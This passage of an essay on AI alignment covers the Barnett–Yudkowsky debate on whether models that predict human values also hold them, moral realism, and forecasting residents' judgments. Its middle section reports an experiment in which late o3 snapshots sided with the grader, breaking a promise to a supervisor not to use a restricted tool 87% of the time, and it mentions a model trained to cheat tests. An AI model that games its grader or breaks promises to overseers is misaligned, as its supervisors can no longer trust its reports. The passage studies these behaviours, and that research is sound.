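Barnett argued that GPT-4 should have made MIRI's researchers more optimistic, because they had called it hard to specify a function that gives the value of any outcome. People could already describe an outcome to GPT-4 and get a judgment nearly as good as an average person's. He thought this came close to providing the function, in a form that anyone could consult. He didn't expect AIs in the near future to make the kind of mistake the magic broom makes in *Fantasia*, when Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares had called that scene a fairly realistic depiction of AI. Barnett granted that MIRI's researchers had always expected a superintelligence to understand people. He also didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, and someone would still have to make an AI pursue the outcomes that the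 function rated highly.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He thinks making an AI's beliefs accurate is straightforward in theory, but shaping its preferences is hard. On his account, the complexity of human values matters because all that detail has to get into the AI's preferences, not just its predictions. Another participant noted that a program that phones a random stranger and asks what is good would also be very short, but wouldn't do much to make a superintelligence safe.

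Other participants thought the distinction didn't fit language models well. A model acts by producing text, so there is little difference between predicting a helpful answer and giving one. One participant asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences and didn't share them. Another accepted that current models care about people's preferences, but doubted that they still would if they also cared about something else, such as accurate predictions, or searched much harder for ways to achieve their goals. This last version of the dispute is the most useful because researchers can test it.

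Barnett offers strong evidence that models have learned people's ordinary judgments, fairly strong evidence that they will report those judgments, and weaker evidence that they will act on them when something else earns more reward.

### When the grader and the developers want different things

Højmark and colleagues tested this by teaching models the conflicting wishes of two parties. In early trials, they had taught a model the wishes of only one party, and it assumed that the others agreed. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain programming style, concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style.

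In the main experiment, one copy of a model read invented documents in which the grader rewarded a style and another party preferred the opposite. A second copy read documents with the two preferences swapped. The gap between how often the two copies used the style measured how much the model favored the grader's preference over the other party's. The styles were trivial, such as whether to build a list in one line or with a loop. The other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional European regulation. About 4,600 documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers, described each party's preferences. They didn't describe how AI models behaved, so a model couldn't simply imitate that behavior.

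Across 14 coding tests, later snapshots of o3 sided with the grader more on average than earlier ones, while their choices between the other parties changed comparatively little. To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each copy had been trained to please. The researchers also applied it to a version of the same model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. That version shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

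The broken-promises test mentioned earlier is the most relevant. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete its task. The table shows how often the model did what the grader wanted, calculated from the rates of broken promises.

| What the documents described | Early snapshot | Late snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Broke promise 40% of the time | Broke promise 87% of the time |
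| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Broke promise 24% of the time | Broke promise 9% of the time |
| Average share of choices that suited the grader | 58% | 89% |

The late snapshot usually did what the grader rewarded, whether that meant lying or being honest, although it had read just as much about what the leadership wanted. It sometimes acknowledged the conflict in its reasoning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a test in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. The paper also describes a simpler case, without invented documents, in which a user asked a late snapshot for a random odd number. A stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

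These snapshots had no safety training, so the results don't show how the released o3 behaves. The researchers also can't rule out that something else about the documents favoured one party. Still, the results are good evidence that a working system can know what its developers want and do something else, and that more training can make this more common. A forecaster is also trained with a grader, and what the grader rewards could conflict with what the forecaster's users want.

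### Whether a truth-seeker would become good

Musk's argument requires only that an AI find people interesting. In a more ambitious argument, an AI devoted to the truth would discover what is morally right and then do it. That argument works only if moral facts exist, the AI can find them, and believing them would motivate it to act on them.

Philosophers dispute all three. Moral realists such as Derek Parfit hold that some acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that ordinary moral claims assume that objective values exist, and that none do, partly because they would be unlike anything else in the universe. If Mackie was right, a perfectly accurate AI would conclude that nothing is objectively wrong.

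If there are moral facts, no instrument detects them. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that evolution shaped people's moral attitudes for reasons unconnected with any independent moral truth, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the two matched. An AI that learned morality from human writing would have the same problem. A moral realist can answer that people discover mathematical truths by reasoning, and that a much better reasoner might discover moral truths the same way.

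An epistemic objective would give the AI little help in doing so. Forecasts are scored against events, so two moral theories that predict the same events get the same score. A theory that kindness is good and a theory that cruelty is good could make identical predictions about what people will do, like the two theories about the woman and the doors. Armstrong and Mindermann connect their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions.

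Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. Michael Smith has argued that anyone who judges an act to be right is motivated to do it unless she is irrational. David Brink replies that someone could recognise her moral obligations and remain indifferent to them. Bostrom argued that his orthogonality thesis could hold even if moral facts motivate every fully rational agent, because a system might excel at prediction and planning but lack something else that full rationality requires.

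If each of the three requirements were 60% likely, given the ones before it, the argument would have about a 22% chance of working. The AI's discoveries might also be unwelcome. For example, if the right act were always the one that produced the most pleasure, the AI might replace people with creatures that feel more of it.

### Asking a model how people would judge a plan

People could still use accurate predictions of their own judgments without relying on the AI to care about anything. Barnett suggests asking a model which outcomes are good, and this would work if people still made the decisions themselves.

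Suppose a city council has 300 proposals for new roads and can't consult residents about them all. It could use a model to predict what share of residents would approve of each proposal after hearing its main consequences. It could then choose 15 proposals at random, consult residents on those, and compare the forecasts with the results. If the forecasts were often wrong by 20 percentage points, the council would know not to rely on the rest.

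The forecasts would predict what residents would think, and residents can be wrong. If they didn't know that a road would flood the houses beside it, they might approve of it, and an accurate model would predict their approval. The council should therefore get a separate forecast of the flooding and ask how residents would judge the road if they knew about it. It would also have to decide how to word the questions, because even their order can change what people say about their own values.

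The council shouldn't have an AI search millions of possible roads for the one with the highest predicted approval, for the same reason an agent's search could defeat LawZero's guardrail. With 300 proposals written by people who weren't trying to exploit the model, its mistakes would mostly be accidental, and the council could examine the few proposals it was seriously considering.
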